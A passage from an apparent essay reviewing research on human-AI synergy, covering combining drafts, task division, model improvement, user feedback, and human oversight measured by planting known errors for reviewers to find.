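Counting dots is very different from professional work, and real models' confidence rarely separates right answers from wrong ones so cleanly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

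### Combining parts of two drafts

The model of disagreements leaves out the possibility of combining two written drafts. Suppose each of the two theories in the wine-auction case is worth 50 points. A lawyer's draft earns 40 for the first and 20 for the second, a total of 60. The AI's draft earns 25 and 45, a total of 70. Combining the lawyer's treatment of the first theory with the AI's treatment of the second would earn 85. The lawyer might also think of an argument that is in neither draft, perhaps prompted by the AI's.

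This may be why synergy was higher for creative tasks in 2024. But the lawyer still has to recognise the better treatment of each theory, and the parts have to fit together, which may have been the problem with the AI-altered beauty ads. Participants in the German experiment could combine drafts in this way, but there was no sign that their work was better than the best AI system's.

Dividing the work between people and AI in advance reduces the need to judge every answer, but the task has to split sensibly. In another test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into about nine subtasks on average and gave people the ones where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by about 42 on graduate-level science questions. The test had only 122 items from eight sources.

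It didn't help at all with detecting deception. The model split the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, into subtasks, but none of them was to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### Whether newer models would change the results

Margondai and colleagues object to the 2024 averages because most of the experiments behind them used older AI systems. The 2026 analysis partly answers this objection, since the pattern was the same with generative AI. But it excludes preprints, and peer review takes time, so many of its experiments probably used models that are no longer current.

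As AI models improve, people using them may find it easier to beat both people alone and AI alone on tasks where the models used to be weak, but harder on tasks where the models already lead. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, and the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 40% of the time, the person must settle more than 78% of their disagreements correctly to do better with the AI than either does alone. That threshold falls to 50% if the AI is right 70% of the time, then rises to 89% if it is right 95% of the time.

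HealthBench illustrates the second effect, since doctors' edits improved chatbot replies from older models but not from newer ones. On tasks where AI is already ahead, experiments with older models are more likely to overstate today's synergy than to understate it, unless newer models are also much better at showing when they may be wrong.

### Whether the users had enough practice

The participants may also have been too inexperienced with the AI to work well with it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, about thirty tasks and no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right.

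When the AI explained its answers and participants received feedback, synergy averaged +0.30 (interval −0.18 to +0.48). With explanations but no feedback, it averaged −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). People may need feedback to learn when a convincing explanation is wrong. Li and Steyvers also gave feedback after every round, and found synergy when the AI's confidence was informative.

This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it is still thin. The +0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks or more informative AI.

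Feedback at work is often slower and less clear than in an experiment. A lawyer may not find out for years, or ever, that a contract clause was weak. Firms could imitate the experiments by having staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, but this is difficult for work with several defensible answers.

### When a person must answer for the result

Average quality may be the wrong goal when a doctor or lawyer is responsible for the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in their 2024 analysis that keeping people involved can be worthwhile if they prevent rare, severe errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

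Suppose an AI alone makes five errors in 100 cases, one of them serious. People using it make seven errors in 100 cases, but only one serious error in 500 cases. If an ordinary error counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious one as 50, the AI alone causes 54 units per 100 cases (4 + 50), and people using it cause 16.8 (6.8 + 10). Synergy in accuracy is −2 percentage points, but involving people prevents more than two thirds of the harm.

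Ferrario and colleagues add that an average can hide worse results for a particular group of patients or clients. Synergy can also be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the next patient.

These arguments support keeping a person involved only if that person catches serious errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies call for. If the person responsible for the work approves everything, clients have someone to hold accountable, but the work is no safer.

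Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many the reviewer finds. If a firm plants 40 errors in AI drafts and a lawyer finds 30, the detection rate is 75%. The firm should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would find all 40.
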